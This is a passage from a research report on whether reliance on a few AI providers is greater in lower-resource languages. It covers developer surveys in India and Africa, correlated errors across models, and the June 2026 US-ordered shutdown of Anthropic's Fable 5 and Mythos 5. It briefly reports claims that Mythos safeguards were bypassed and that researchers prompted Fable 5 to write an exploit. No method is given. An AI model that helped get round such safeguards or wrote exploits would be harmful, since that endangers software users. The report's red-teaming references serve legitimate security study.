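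These gains did not leave Korea dependent on OpenAI. By September 2026, Gemini had 30.6% of Korean visits and Claude had 9.8%. The index was 4,229, lower than in any of the four English-speaking countries.

### What Indian developers use

The claim that about 75% of Indian AI startups rely on Western models probably comes from a survey by the venture firm Activate. According to Open Source For You's *India Talks Open Source But Runs On Closed AI APIs*, the 244 respondents were founders, developers and technology chiefs. They reported that 74% of deployments used proprietary Western models through an API, 13% used open-source models and 13% used models the company had trained or customised itself. The 74% is a share of deployments, not startups, and "Western" covers several competing companies.

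Activate's *How India's Top CTOs Are Using AI* reports that OpenAI had 48% of production use in the earlier survey, Anthropic 25% and Google 15%. If these are shares of a single total, the index is between about 3,150 and 3,300, depending on how the other 12% is divided. Momentic's figures for Indian consumers give an index of 4,659. Use among Indian developers would then be less concentrated than chatbot use among Indian consumers, though still well above the regulators' threshold.

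The Linux Foundation (2026), in a report with Meta, found that 76% of Indian startups use open-source AI. This figure and the 74% from the other survey can both be true, because a startup may transcribe calls with an open-source model and send harder questions to OpenAI. Meta has an interest in the result, since it publishes the Llama models.

Larger companies spread their use across more providers. Activate's second survey covered senior technology leaders at 77 Indian companies, including the online retailer Meesho and the payments company Pine Labs. The companies used three model vendors on average, and 44% used all three of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forty-eight percent of the companies used Chinese open-weight models, as did 66% of those with more than 2,000 employees.

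These numbers show that Indian companies have access to several providers, but not how easily they could do without one of them. A company that sends 95% of its requests to OpenAI and tries out two rivals counts as having three vendors. Small developers are probably less able to use several vendors, as 60% of respondents to the first survey spent under $2,400 a month. Activate's published results also don't separate products in English from products in Hindi or Tamil, and the developers of a coding tool might have very different choices from those of a Tamil helpline.

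### African startups

The evidence from Africa is weaker. Techsoma cites a 2023 survey of 120 African startups in which 82% depended on foreign APIs for at least one core function. More than half said that local alternatives were unavailable or unreliable. But APIs connect all kinds of software, so the 82% may include startups that use foreign APIs for payments or maps rather than AI. The startups may also depend on many different foreign suppliers, and the survey predates almost every model in use today.

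TechCabal's *23 startups laying the groundwork for Africa’s AI growth* excludes any company whose product simply calls an OpenAI or Anthropic model. It therefore shows that some African companies own models and data, but not how common such companies are. The article cites an estimate by the network AfriLabs that over 2,400 African startups were working on or with AI in 2024. Somebody would have to survey a random sample of these startups to find out which models they use and for which languages.

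One Ugandan project shows that limited language support can also push developers away from the American market leaders. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading models favour the languages with the most speakers. They built two models for Ugandan languages on Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and report the best comprehension scores so far for most of those languages. The gap in language support led to a new supplier, though one that still depended on a foreign base model.

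### Models inside public services

FarmerChat, which answers farmers' questions about crops, pests and weather, is the clearest case of a large service relying on one provider. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), it has more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil and runs on OpenAI models, including a fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini. Digital Green, the non-profit behind the service, is building it into public farm-advice programmes and telecom networks.

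Digital Green says it made this choice because of cost, not language. In its paper *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), researchers trained models on expert-checked facts and tested them on questions from the Indian state of Bihar. A smaller tuned model got the facts right at least as often as frontier models, at a fraction of the cost. Because a cheaper model is good enough, Digital Green should have more models to choose from, although tuning also makes it harder to switch away from OpenAI.

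Other services use more than one supplier. In ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa*, the Kenyan company Cliniva describes a women's health chatbot built on OpenAI resources and MedGemma, Google's open medical models. The article also describes the non-profit Jacaranda Health's Swahili text-message service for pregnant women, but doesn't name its model. Omissions like this make it impossible to calculate a concentration index for public services from press reports.

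Even a list with one model per service would be incomplete, because a service can also depend on speech and translation systems. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice services in Kenya and Bihar. A farmer's spoken question goes through speech recognition and translation before it reaches the language model, and the answer is then translated back and spoken in a synthetic voice. Collis and colleagues found that weak speech recognition and translation for lower-resource languages reduced the quality of the whole service.

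Each step of a voice service can have a different supplier. Suppose language models from five companies can advise on maize in English, but only one company's speech recognition can transcribe the farmer's speech. A survey of language models alone would show five possible providers and miss the service's dependence on the speech recognition company.

### Could something other than language explain the pattern?

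Among consumers, Gemini's share averages 32% in the 12 non-English countries, about twice its 16% share in the four English-speaking ones. This would fit with Gemini losing less quality outside English than its rivals, as it did in Meta's tests of AI agents. But Gemini does best in Italy, where it leads ChatGPT with 44.8% of visits, compared with about 21% in France and Germany. All three languages have plenty of text, and no test suggests that Gemini is twice as good in Italian as in French.

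Gemini's popularity also doesn't closely follow Android's, even though Google includes Gemini on Android phones. Nearly all phones in India run Android, yet Gemini has 20.2% of web visits there, compared with 35.5% in Japan, where iPhones are unusually common. But web visits are a poor test of bundling because they don't count people who open Gemini in the preinstalled app.

India also offers a test of whether telecom deals win users for an AI provider. Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk* describes how the phone company Airtel offered its customers a free year of Perplexity's paid service. In September 2026 Perplexity had 0.9% of Indian visits, the same as its worldwide share. This may understate the deal's effect, because some subscriptions may have ended by then and Perplexity's users favour its app. OpenAI and Google were competing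 for the same users. OpenAI offered a ChatGPT plan at 399 rupees a month, and Google gave students free access to Gemini's paid tier.

Use of English is probably the hardest explanation to separate from the quality of local-language support. The Citizen's *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT* reports that 42.1% of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in the world in 2025. Kenyan schools teach mostly in English, and how well rival models handle Swahili could help explain ChatGPT's popularity only if Kenyans write to it in Swahili. User counts don't show which language people use, and they also leave out Kenyans with no internet access.

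Contracts and funding can influence an organisation's choice of provider more than any test score. OpenAI helped launch the accelerator that supported Cliniva, and donors paid for part of the OpenAI programme for clinics that starts in Rwanda. ThePrint reports that India's Tata Group announced one of the world's largest deployments of ChatGPT's business version. One such agreement may lead thousands of employees to start using a provider, whatever language they speak.

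### A study that could isolate language

The cleanest test would compare languages within one country. Kenyans who write in Swahili and Kenyans who write in English face the same telecom offers, exchange rate and restrictions on foreign services. With a sample of requests labeled by provider, task and language, researchers could calculate a separate concentration index for each language. A marketplace such as OpenRouter already has the provider for each request, and software could identify the language without anyone reading the messages.

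People who write in Swahili may still differ from those who write in English. For example, they may have less money and use only free chatbots. Researchers could control for these differences by following people who write in both languages. If the same person uses three providers in English but only one in Swahili for similar tasks, income and choice of phone can't explain the difference.

The release of a new model would provide a further test, if it was much better in Swahili than its predecessor but only slightly better in English. Let S₁ and S₂ be the index for Swahili before and after the release, and E₁ and E₂ the index for English. The estimated effect of the improvement in Swahili is

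(S₂ − S₁) − (E₂ − E₁).

Suppose the Swahili index falls from 6,500 to 5,000 and the English one from 4,500 to 4,300. The effect is the difference between the two changes, −1,300, which would mean that a lack of good Swahili models had been adding to concentration. The calculation assumes that both indices would have moved by the same amount without the release. A Swahili advertising campaign at the same time would break that assumption, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with other languages and releases.

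Most languages have too few public services for such an index, so an experiment with buyers would work better. Researchers could test several models in the local language and give the results to a randomly chosen half of a group of health and farming agencies. If those agencies then chose a wider range of providers than the rest, buyers had been missing adequate models. If nearly all of them still chose the same provider, the researchers could check whether its model was the only one that passed the tests and, if not, ask the agencies why they hadn't chosen an adequate alternative.

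## Do services that share a model, or use similar models, fail together?

Services that depend on one provider stop together when its servers do, and services that ask the same model the same question usually make the same mistakes. Services that use different companies' models also share more mistakes than chance would predict, although researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models. Nobody seems to have measured whether the overlap is larger in Khmer or Hausa than in English, and the indirect evidence is mixed. A shortage of text can leave the same gap in every model's training, which could increase the overlap, but it also widens the difference between strong and weak models, which could reduce it.

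### Four kinds of shared failure

Suppose four helplines in Kenya answer questions in Swahili, all through one provider's model. If the provider's servers go down, all four stop at once. If an update makes the model misread Swahili clock times, which count the hours from sunrise, all four start giving callers wrong appointment times together. If the model has always confused two drugs with similar names, all four repeat the mistake for as long as they use the model. If the model can't handle a caller's dialect, none of the four can help that caller.

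| Failure | What the services have in common | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A provider, host or cloud | Everyone, at once |
| Faulty update | A model version that the provider controls | Staff, once complaints form a pattern |
| Shared wrong answer | A model, training text or translation step | Often nobody |
| Repeated exclusion | Any of these, plus the same caller or applicant | Mainly the person turned away |

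A helpline that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would avoid the provider's outages and updates, but the model would still confuse drug names. Switching to a rival provider might fix the confusion as well, unless the rival's model had learned from the same misleading web pages. A provider or government can also withdraw a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. A withdrawal cuts services off as suddenly as an outage but may last much longer.

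### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, can do harm even when nothing breaks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

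In this invented example, only one of three candidates would do the job well. Each recruiter ranks the good candidate first two-thirds of the time, second one-sixth of the time and third one-sixth of the time. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. The recruiters make their mistakes independently of one another. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

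| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires the good candidate 90.0% of the time. If each had used its own recruiter instead, that figure would have been 91.7%, and each firm would have been slightly better off. When the algorithm ranks the good candidate last, the second firm misses the candidate too because it has the same list. If the first firm's recruiter had missed the good candidate, the second firm's recruiter would have hired that candidate three times in four.

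Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate recruiters are, if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The other is that a firm that hires second gets a better candidate, on average, when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

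*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) gives a limit on the size of the loss, which the 2021 paper does not. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The best total value that firms could get from the available advice is at most twice what they get when each chooses for itself and none would gain by switching. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the invented case, the firms find the good candidate 95% of the time under the best arrangement, where one uses the algorithm and the other its recruiter, and 90% of the time when each chooses for itself. The ratio is about 1.06.

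The proof splits the value of the best arrangement into two parts. The first comes from candidates whom other firms, in the actual outcome, hire before a given firm's turn. If this part is at least half of the value, the actual outcome includes that value too. Otherwise, more than half comes from candidates who are still available, and the firms could have claimed that value by switching to the advice they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, together they must already be getting at least that much.

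A limit that still allows half the value to be lost is only mildly reassuring, and it holds only if each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A screening model that regularly ranked strong applications in Tigrinya below weaker ones in English would violate this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the limit weakens as such bias grows, and that there is no limit if bias is unrestricted.

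Firms can also reduce the harm themselves. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that total welfare can improve greatly when firms use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of simply following its recommendation.

All these results concern competition for a limited supply of people. They could apply to Tigrinya speakers seeking jobs or scholarships, but a clinic loses nothing when another clinic gives the same correct advice. The danger for clinics that share a model is that they all give the same wrong advice.

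### People whom every service turns away

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at applicants instead of firms. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and 3 means three times as much.

One experiment compared models trained on credit and census records to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. In one set-up, all the models were trained on the same people's records, and in the other, each was trained on a different random sample. Models trained on the same records generally, but not always, failed the same people more often. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two set-ups, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference. The overlap in failures was also larger for individuals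 than for racial groups, so an audit of groups can overlook people whom every model fails.

Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues built pairs of programs to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Pairs trained from scratch had more overlapping failures than pairs built on CLIP, a shared image model. In text tests with programs built on the language model RoBERTa, overlap was highest when they left RoBERTa itself unchanged, as they had expected. But retraining less than 0.1% of its parameters led to about as much overlap as retraining all of them.

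These models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to today's chatbots. The results do suggest that two services tuned from the same base model don't necessarily share all its failures, and that the number of parameters they have in common doesn't reliably predict how many failures they will share.

Raghavan has since become one of the main sceptics about the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. A shared algorithm can rank them in six ways, and a given person comes last and gets no job in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the same person gets no job in 12. The chance is one in three either way. Even with a shared algorithm, someone rejected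 by the first firm can be hired by the second, because the runner-up moves to the top of the list once the first firm has hired the top-ranked applicant.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that several independent algorithms together contain more information than a single one of similar quality and so should find better candidates. A vendor could get the same benefit by combining many algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove.

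Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the exclusion argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed, but many public services have no such limit. A benefits office can approve every eligible claim, and a helpline can try to help every caller. If speech recognition fails for the same Luo speaker at every helpline, nobody else gets help in her place, and a different system at one helpline might mean one more person gets help. They accept this reasoning for firms that hire everyone above a fixed score, but set the case aside because it assumes that variety creates jobs. Variety among helplines, however, could increase the number of people served. The exclusion argument is therefore stronger for health advice and benefits than for hiring, the example its supporters use most.

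### The chance of failing on the same case

Let p be the share of cases on which one service fails, q the share on which another fails, and ρ the correlation between their failures. Then

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. Its first term, pq, is how often both services would fail if their failures were independent. The correlation ρ is zero if the failures are independent, positive if the services tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts it into a difference in probability. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each service's results vary between success and failure. It is largest when both services fail half the time.

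The table uses invented failure rates, 5% for a service in English and 20% for one in a lower-resource language. The last column is the ratio that Bommasani and colleagues use.

| Each service fails on | Correlation | Both fail on | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 1.0 times |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.15% | 8.6 times |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 0.4 | 10.4% | 2.6 times |
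| 20% | 1 | 20% | 5.0 times |

If the correlation is 0.4 in English and only 0.1 in the other language, the two services still fail together more than twice as often in the other language because each fails more often. The ratio, however, falls from 8.6 in English to 1.4 in the other language. A study that reported only the ratio or the correlation could make the lower-resource language look safer, even though its speakers would get two bad answers more often.

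When two models both fail very often, they mostly fail on the same inputs, however correlated their errors are. Human raters found both GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 almost useless for translating into Fongbe. If each failed on 95% of sentences, they would fail together on at least 90%.

The correlation also can't reach 1 when the failure rates differ. If one service fails on 10% of cases and the other on 40%, they can't both fail on more than 10%, and ρ can't exceed 0.41. Unequal performance across languages can therefore lower the correlation between a strong model and a weak one, even if the weak model fails on every case the strong one does.

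Joint failure can also be measured for outages, with moments of the year as the cases instead of questions. Two services that are each down 0.1% of the time lose about nine hours a year. They will be down together for about half a minute of the year if their outages are independent, but for the full nine hours if a shared provider causes all the outages.

Sharing a single component can make two services' errors highly correlated. Suppose two clinics use different medical models but the same program to translate patients' questions into English. The program garbles 8% of questions so badly that both clinics answer wrongly. On the rest, each medical model errs independently 5% of the time. Each clinic is then wrong on 12.6% of questions, and both are wrong on 8.2%, compared with 1.6% if the clinics' errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.60. English speakers don't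 need the translation step, so this source of shared failure is specific to other languages.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

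Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did open-weight models with the same architecture. But accurate models also agreed more than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. A ministry that replaces one leading model with another may therefore get more similar answers than it would expect from two different companies. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which would normally be counted as independent suppliers, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

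The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while ρ in the formula depends on how often both are wrong. Both numbers matter to a patient who asks two services. If the wrong answers differ, the patient has a warning that at least one is wrong, but if they match, the second seems to confirm the first.

Random choice is also a low baseline, because exam writers usually include a tempting wrong option. Suppose the three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of all mistakes. Two independent models would then give the same wrong answer to 46% of the questions they both miss, well above the 33% that Kim and colleagues use as their baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

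*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tests this kind of result on data from the same two leaderboards. Its statistical model assigns a difficulty to each answer option as well as an ability to each AI model. Much of the excess correlation then disappears, and for some pairs of AI models it turns slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the earlier study, whose finding it weakens.

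In a second experiment, the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data. The models appeared almost uncorrelated because the method treated every mistake they had in common as a sign of a hard question. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. If nearly all models are alike, the same effect could hide their similarity across the whole market, and the paper leaves open whether this has happened on Helm.

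For lower-resource languages, adjusting for question difficulty could remove the effect being measured. A question about a Khmer land document may be hard for every model because none of them trained on Khmer legal text. This would count as difficulty in the statistical model, but it is also a shared gap in training. Whatever the cause, a user gains nothing by switching between two services that both get the question wrong. The cause matters more to someone deciding what to fix, because adding a second provider won't help if all providers lack the text.

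Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would receive no interviews. Some applicants were poor matches, so not all of these exclusions were mistakes.

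When each firm could hire only one person, the firms did best by using the newest models. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A buyer that picks a much worse model only for variety could lose more than it gains.

Gorecki and Hardt report milder results in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of each prompt. The models were clearly similar, but people rarely faced systematic exclusion with no recourse, and changing the prompt alone changed some of a model's predictions. These results are reassuring for languages in which many models work. If only one does, a person it rejects has no other model to turn to, though a differently worded prompt might still help.

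### Is the overlap larger in lower-resource languages?

Missing data is the main reason to expect more shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers a small group of qualified people who may be missing from the data that several models train on. If the group makes up a share s of the population and the shared sample contains n people, the chance that the sample includes no one from the group is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a group of one in a thousand, that is 37% with a sample of 1,000 people and 0.7% with a sample of 5,000. If the group is missing, every model may reject its members, even if all the models are accurate overall.

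For languages, the problem is probably worse than the formula suggests, because web text is not a random sample of what people say. If nobody has posted clinical advice in Fongbe, collecting five times as many web pages won't add any.

Models may also rely on the same outside view of a country. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* compares models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia and finds that the claims reflect English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge. If the English account of a local custom is wrong, models from competing companies could all repeat the error. The study does not measure how often the models are wrong.

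Models are less likely to fail together when their skill in a language differs. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests how well the model Jev marks answers as right or wrong. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of its judgements changed from correct in English to incorrect, and 1.4% changed the other way. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev rejected in English but accepted in low-resource languages. These made up 8.25% of Jev's judgements in those languages, compared with 1.03% of GPT-6.1's, so the two models can have shared few of these errors. A service that used GPT-6.1 to check Jev's marking would catch many mistakes that appear only outside English.

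*MGSM-Pro* (2026) found a similar split in school mathematics. DeepSeek V3 misunderstood the language in fewer than 10% of cases in every high-resource language, but in 62% of cases in Twi. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, but it misunderstood the language consistently less often than DeepSeek. Neither model's arithmetic changed much across languages. The extra errors in Twi came mainly from misreading the question, which the two models do at different rates.

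A lower-resource language may therefore reduce the correlation between a strong model's errors and a weak model's errors. But the weak model may be too poor to use in that language, which leaves the buyer with one supplier. Two models that are both good enough to use in such a language are a better test, but neither study measures how often such a pair fails on the same questions.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) counts the errors that four models from different companies share about little-known writing systems. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether the script runs from right to left. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their errors were independent, multiplying their error rates would give only about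 five or six shared errors.

That comparison ignores difficulty, which can account for most of the difference. If each model got the hardest tenth of the questions wrong 85% of the time and did much better on the rest, models that erred independently would still share almost 160 errors. The models also differed in which scripts they handled well, with only moderate correlations (0.37 to 0.58) between their accuracies by script.

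Some of the 172 shared errors may not be errors. About 75 of them concern whether a script has a religious use, and Fukui acknowledges that informed people could disagree with the answer key on this point. If the key is wrong, four models that answered correctly are counted as failing together. In the other 97 shared errors, the models were still more likely to credit a script with a feature it lacks than to overlook one it has.

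Fukui attributes the pattern to the web text on which all four models trained, and ultimately to the empires that suppressed many of the scripts. Shared training text is a plausible cause, but the study did not vary it. The study also asked its questions in English and only about scripts, so it can't show whether the models would make the same mistakes when a user writes in Fulani or Cherokee.

Researchers could measure the overlap directly with data that benchmark developers already collect. They would need each model's result on each question, for the same questions in English and several lower-resource languages, and could then calculate p, q and ρ for each language. Native speakers would have to check the questions first, because translation faults like those that Peter and colleagues found can make every model fail the same question, which would exaggerate shared failure most in the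 languages with the poorest translations.

### When models sound alike

A larger body of research measures how similar models' answers are, whether or not they are correct. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 44 models told to pick any word they liked chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) gives the example that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might write ten different ones, while ten models may give much the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, 2025) found that 81% of pairs of answers from the same model remained very similar even with settings meant to increase variety.

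*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) extended this research beyond English. The researchers gave 23 open-weight models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. Volunteers had already written roughly three answers to each prompt. Software turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists to score how similar the answers were, with identical answers scoring 1.

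| Answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to another model therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person. This was true in every language except Basque, where answers varied more between models than between people.

Models that translated better into a language also gave less varied answers in it. This may be partly because very weak models produce nonsense, and one model's nonsense rarely resembles another's. For example, Davey and colleagues found incoherent text from the smallest models in Japanese and Basque. But the link remained when they left out cases in which a model often failed to write in the right language, so nonsense probably isn't the whole explanation.

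Better support for a language could thus make answers in it more uniform, but the evidence is only an association found by comparing models within each language. The association disappeared when the researchers averaged over models and compared whole languages.

Similar wording is also a poor measure of shared error. Two clinics that tell a mother to give her child oral rehydration salts will use nearly the same words, and both will be right. If one clinic recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other recommends 50, their sentences will be almost identical, but at least one will be dangerous. Two answers can also both be wrong in different words. A drop in similarity could mean that the models have become more independent, or that one of them can no longer write the language.

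The choice of languages also limits the study. Ten of the 13 are European, none is African or South Asian, and Davey and colleagues consider only Basque truly low-resource. Basque had the smallest gap between models and people, but one language isn't enough to tell whether that is typical of languages with little text or peculiar to Basque. The prompts also differed between languages, so some of the variation may come from their topics. The study included none of the closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that many services depend on.

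### Shared gaps in safety testing

Different companies may also overlook the same weaknesses because their tests leave out the same languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Safety training outside English is rare and covers only a handful of high-resource languages. The forum is an industry group, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

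Thin testing leaves buyers without the evidence to tell whether models are unsafe in the untested languages, or whether they fail in the same way. For example, a ministry that wanted two independent suppliers for a Hausa health line could compare their safety results in English and find different weaknesses. If neither company had tested in Hausa, both models might still give the same dangerous answer in that language, and the ministry would have to run its own tests to find the problem before callers received that answer.

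## What happens when a provider or government withdraws access?

On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The public model came back on July 1. The case shows that access to a model can end within hours. It is much weaker evidence about language, because English speakers lost the models too, and nobody seems to have recorded what speakers of Hausa or Khmer lost. Retired versions, price changes and updates attract less attention, but they eventually affect every service that pays for access to a model.

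### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Commerce Department's letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them to foreigners within the country. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that the administration had already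 tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In *Claude Fable 5 Was Switched Off* (2026), khanmjk describes opening a coding tool in South Africa the day after the shutdown and reading that the model might not exist.

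The company complied but disputed the reasons. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested Fable 5 before the shutdown therefore got back a slightly different service.

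### Reactions outside the United States

The order made no exception for allies. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before. Canada had also just gained access, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*.

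Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but it would be a mistake not to diversify. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the withdrawn model. Unless those hospitals had early access to Fable 5, their pilots had run for at most three days. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Finland called for more European AI capacity.

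Businesses had mostly not planned for such an order. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously and that no alternative was ready. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty. Many buyers may therefore have known about the risk but judged it too small to be worth paying to avoid.

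Commentators disagree about what the order was for. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the arrival of the "kill switch", the power to turn off a foreign country's technology remotely. Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, argues that it was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. The order targeted foreigners, but the stated reason was a security flaw in two models, and Anthropic's older models kept working abroad.

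A government's motive for withdrawing access affects which services are at risk next. A farm-advice service on an older, cheaper model is at little risk if governments act only on dangerous capabilities, but any model could be cut off if they use access as a bargaining tool.

India asked for protection against a repeat. Its top technology official, S. Krishnan, said the United States had promised not to cut off access once granted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Such a promise doesn't cover models India hasn't yet received.

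### What did speakers of smaller languages lose?

There appears to be no published account of losses by language. The customer in South Africa lost a coding tool. The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a risk to Indian public services but no harm. An AI system classified the incident from press coverage, so the entry is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

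Large losses are unlikely because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A health ministry, for example, would probably not have moved a Yoruba helpline to it that quickly, and if it had, it could have returned to the model it was using the week before. The shutdown therefore showed how quickly access can end, but not what happens to a service that has relied on a model for years.

Anthropic's tests give some idea of what users could lose in a longer withdrawal. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages, but an average doesn't show what Yoruba speakers in particular would lose. Its *Multilingual support* gives results by language for four newer models, from the most capable, Fable 5.2, to the smallest, Haiku 5.5, as percentages of each model's own English score.

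| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Spanish scores half a point lower on Opus 5.5 than on Fable 5.2, and Yoruba scores 2.2 points lower. On Haiku 5.5, Spanish scores 1.7 points lower than on Fable 5.2, and Yoruba 11.5 points lower. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, so these losses are in addition to any loss for English speakers. An order that removes only the most capable models would therefore probably hurt Yoruba speakers more than Spanish speakers.

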